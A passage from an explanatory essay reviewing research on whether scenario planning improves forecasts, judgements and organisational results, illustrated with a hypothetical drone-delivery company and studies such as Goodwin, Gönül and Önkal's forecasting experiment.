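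Scaling the weights back to 100 per cent doesn't solve the problem if the planners split only one of the ranges. If the split raises the top range from 20 to 30 per cent and the others stay at 50 and 30, the total is 110, and scaling reduces the top range only to 27 per cent. A capacity of 150 then has a higher expected profit than a capacity of 50 (44.5 against 38.9), so the company would build three times as much because somebody had described the good outcome in more detail. Planners can reduce this risk by giving each range about the same number of stories, or by asking for the weights before anyone reads the stories.

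Schoemaker thought that scenario planners could use one such error to offset another. People usually give extreme outcomes too little weight, and a vivid story about an extreme outcome makes it seem likelier. This may work, but nothing ensures that the two errors are the same size.

Derbyshire and colleagues doubt that scenario planning works through the conjunction fallacy. They say that Phadnis and colleagues did not replicate Schoemaker's finding in their workshops, and that a separate experiment of their own also failed to replicate it. Schoemaker objected that the workshops had not produced results opposite to his. Derbyshire (2023) correctly replied that failing to replicate a result is different from finding the opposite. But the workshops were a weak test of the idea, because the experts said how sure they were about investments and never compared the probability of a detailed story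 with that of a simpler one.

Anyone can now get a detailed story from a language model in seconds. Abdelwahed and colleagues cite evidence that these stories read smoothly but are often inconsistent, and that invented facts make them less credible. Smooth writing could make a contradictory future seem likely, so planners need the coherence checks at least as much for an AI's draft as for their own. We don't yet know whether AI-written scenarios lead to better or worse decisions. Chermack and colleagues call AI an under-explored topic in scenario planning, and several papers about it did not pass review for the journal issue they edited in 2026.

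### Do forecasts become more accurate?

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested forecast accuracy directly. They showed 68 business students 20 weeks of demand for each of six phones and tablets. The students forecast demand for week 21 and decided how many of each product to make, up to 750 units in total. One group saw only the past figures. The others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language.

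The demand figures were artificial. They varied at random around 125 units a week, so the best forecast was always 125.

| Group | Students | Average forecast error | Expected sales from the production plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 23 | 16.9 units | 665 units |
| Mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 units | 628 units |
| Strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 units | 643 units |

A standard forecasting program had an average error of 10.7 units. When Goodwin and colleagues replaced the students' forecasts with the program's and adjusted the production plans to match, the gap between the groups' plans was no longer significant. The worse plans therefore seem to have resulted mainly from less accurate forecasts.

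The students relied too heavily on the most recent week's demand, and scenarios made this worse. For the steadier products, an extra 10 units of demand in week 20 raised forecasts by about 11 units among students without scenarios and about 15 among students with them. Goodwin and colleagues think that students who saw demand rise believed the best-case scenario and discounted the worst-case one, while those who saw it fall did the opposite. The figures fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't record which scenario students were thinking about.

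The scenarios didn't eliminate overconfidence either. The students' answers implied that demand typically differed from its average by 5 or 6 units, when the true figure was 12.5 for the steadier products and 25 for the others. Even so, those who had read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting. Users' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a scenario exercise has worked.

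The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage because demand was random. A real dispute with a supplier might well affect sales, but in the experiment a story about one had no bearing on week 21, and the ideal forecaster would have ignored it. The horizon was also only one week, and the students had no part in writing the scenarios. The result is a good reason not to attach a best and a worst case to next month's sales figures, but it is much weaker evidence about a set of scenarios that extends to 2046.

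### Asking for surprising values

The wording of a question can affect the ranges people give more than the scenario material does. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked 264 people with degrees for a high and a low value for both the median British house price a year later and the number of Covid-19 deaths in England in a future month. Everyone saw diagrams, some simple and some complex, of the forces that might push the figure up or down. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" values and another "surprising" ones.

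The table shows the average gap between the high and low house prices. The starting price was about £264,000.

| Word in the question | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 |

The word "surprising" made a significant difference, while the complexity of the diagram did not. The word also widened the ranges for Covid-19 deaths, although a few very large guesses inflated the averages for that question.

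This complicates the usual way of building a grid, in which a group looks for outcomes that are extreme "yet still plausible". Planners choose that wording to get people to look beyond what they consider probable, but the participants treated "plausible" and "probable" much alike. Derbyshire and colleagues did find a modest difference between the two for house prices, though they tested for a difference in only one direction.

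Participants who gave surprising values may simply have been following instructions. The experiment measured the width of the ranges but not how often they contained the true figure, and the participants were not specialists in housing or disease. Still, the method takes little effort to try. The drone planners could ask their specialists for a surprising rate of parcel growth. If the answers ran from −4 to 15 per cent, the planners would know their own range of 2 to 8 per cent left out futures that people could readily describe.

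### Checking old scenarios against events

Some older scenario sets can now be checked against what happened. In 2021 Jiesper Pedersen and colleagues compared several generations of the IPCC's emissions scenarios, including the 40 it published in 2000, with actual carbon dioxide emissions up to 2018. Emissions had stayed close to the middle scenarios in each generation.

That is a better record than missing the range, but it deserves less credit if emissions were unlikely to fall outside it. The drone company's growth rates put the parcel market between 12.2 and 21.6 million in 2036. Suppose that the market grew at a rate within the company's range over ten years in 90 out of 100 comparable cities. The company's planners would then have a 90 per cent chance of being right without knowing anything about their own city. A planner who correctly predicted 15 to 17 million would deserve more credit.

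A total can also stay in the range for the wrong reasons. Emissions might match a scenario because the economy grew more slowly than the scenario assumed, which offset a smaller fall in coal use. A good match in the early decades also does not show which scenario the world will follow later in the century, when the paths are much further apart.

A miss would be equally hard to interpret, because the IPCC gave its scenarios no probabilities, so there was no forecast to score. If a planner gives ranges for many quantities and says each has an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome, other people can check whether about 80 per cent of them do. Without a stated probability, they can only note whether each range contained the outcome.

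### Do people make better decisions?

Scenarios can improve a decision even when they make forecasts worse, if they lead people to consider options or dangers they would have missed. In the third of the early student experiments, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a board may like a project described as having a 70 per cent chance of success but reject it when told it has a 30 per cent chance of failure. According to Phadnis and colleagues, scenarios reduced this bias, and students who used them also rated their decisions more highly. The reduced bias is more useful evidence than the ratings, because Goodwin's students also thought highly of scenarios that had made their forecasts worse.

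Scenarios may also affect the quality of people's ideas. In an experiment described in the University of Twente's *The science of success* (2018), about 70 students developed strategic options for a business. Half used scenarios, and half used SWOT analysis, which lists an organisation's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. On average, the SWOT options were more valuable and slightly more novel. But scores varied more widely among the scenario options, and more of those options scored near the top.

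The university treats this as a success for scenarios because a company wants only the best few ideas, but that argument assumes the company can recognise them. Suppose SWOT options average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, while scenario options average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 11 per cent of scenario options score above 8 and 23 per cent score below 4, compared with 2 per cent of SWOT options in each case. A board that can't tell good ideas from bad ones would do better with SWOT, because SWOT options score higher on average.

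The transport workshops provide the best evidence on real decisions. When experts at the port changed their minds, they tended to do so in line with the scenario they had studied. If their group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent across all investments. If the group had found an investment wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent across all investments.

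The researchers assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the groups should have been broadly similar at the start. However, each group's own vote that morning decided whether an investment counted as useful or wasteful, so part of the result may only reflect people giving consistent answers on the same day. If the effect is real, whoever chooses the scenarios has some influence over the verdict, and a board that studies only the supportive case will probably come to like the project more.

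At a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that kind of infrastructure and decide later. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65 per cent before the workshop to 50 per cent after it. The second most flexible option gained most of that share, rising from 12 to 23 per cent.

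This is encouraging for anyone who uses scenarios to keep options open, but there are three reasons for caution. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The analysis treated 351 pairs of answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. And flexibility is only sometimes better, since a company can lose more by waiting than it gains.

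### Who is hardest to persuade

Scenarios have less effect on people who are confident or successful, and this is the most consistent finding across laboratory, field and case studies. At the port, experts who had been certain of a judgement before the workshop changed it 37 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for all judgements. Phadnis and colleagues note that part of this difference may come from how they measured change, because someone who is already certain that a project is good cannot become more favourable.

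*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) found a similar pattern in a business simulation that players could win only by changing strategy partway through. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one. Imagining these futures helped players less if they had done very well with the old strategy.

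Chermack and colleagues describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 a new director wanted a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one of them, the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, many because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote their own versions built on the old assumptions. But over the following years, the centre formed alliances and partnerships much like those in the rejected scenario.

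One of the two researchers who described this case had spent more than three decades at NASA, so the account has an insider's detail but may also reflect loyalty to the agency. Private companies were soon flying to the space station, which might have pushed the centre towards partnerships even without scenarios.

*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and suggests that interviews beforehand can show whether an organisation is ready. Warning signs include managers who defend a failing strategy, put off a difficult choice or pass it to somebody else. Two cases are limited evidence, but the advice fits the experiments. The drone company could ask each board member in private what would make the depot plan fail. If nobody could think of anything, the board might not be ready, and preparing it would be harder than writing the scenarios.

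### Do organisations get better results?

In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that companies that used scenario planning grew faster, earned more on their capital and were more profitable. Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong companies may be more likely to take up scenario planning, which could explain the finding.

A method that has no effect could still produce such a result if well-run companies were more likely to use it. Suppose 50 well-run companies earn 12 per cent on their capital and 50 badly run ones earn 4 per cent, and that 30 of the well-run companies use scenarios but only ten of the badly run ones do. Even if the scenarios have no effect, the companies that use them earn an average of 10 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the rest.

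A survey that measures planning in one year and profit several years later is somewhat better than one that measures both at once, since the later profit can't have paid for the earlier planning. But good management could still have caused both, because well-run companies often stay well run.

Surveys also have trouble establishing who really uses scenarios, because firms that only publish them can still say they use them. In a study of 24 large Australian companies, summarised by Chermack and colleagues, all had published climate scenarios, but many treated them as a disclosure exercise, and only some could point to a change in their investments, business model or handling of risk.

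Good results can also hide harm. MacKay (2012) studied a top management team that used scenarios extensively and was good at seeing distant developments but poor at interpreting and acting on those close at hand. The damage from such neglect might not show while conditions are favourable, and a survey taken then would link scenario planning to high profits even though it was putting them at risk.

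Some management researchers have long doubted that experiments can do better. Henry Mintzberg objected in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how an organisation behaves. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that doctors test a drug and a programme of social support separately, even if they expect the two to work best together. They recommend using case studies to suggest how scenario planning might work and experiments to test one step at a time. This approach seems right for judgement and decisions, where researchers can measure a result the same day.

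The effect of scenario planning on profit is much harder to test. A large company could draw lots to decide which of its regional managers attend a scenario workshop, then compare their regions' results ten years later. Suppose profit margins typically vary by 10 percentage points between regions, and the workshop adds 1 point. By the usual rule for planning experiments, the company would need about 1,600 regions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many regions, and fewer would wait ten years, so the claim that scenario planning improves results will probably remain untested for a long time.
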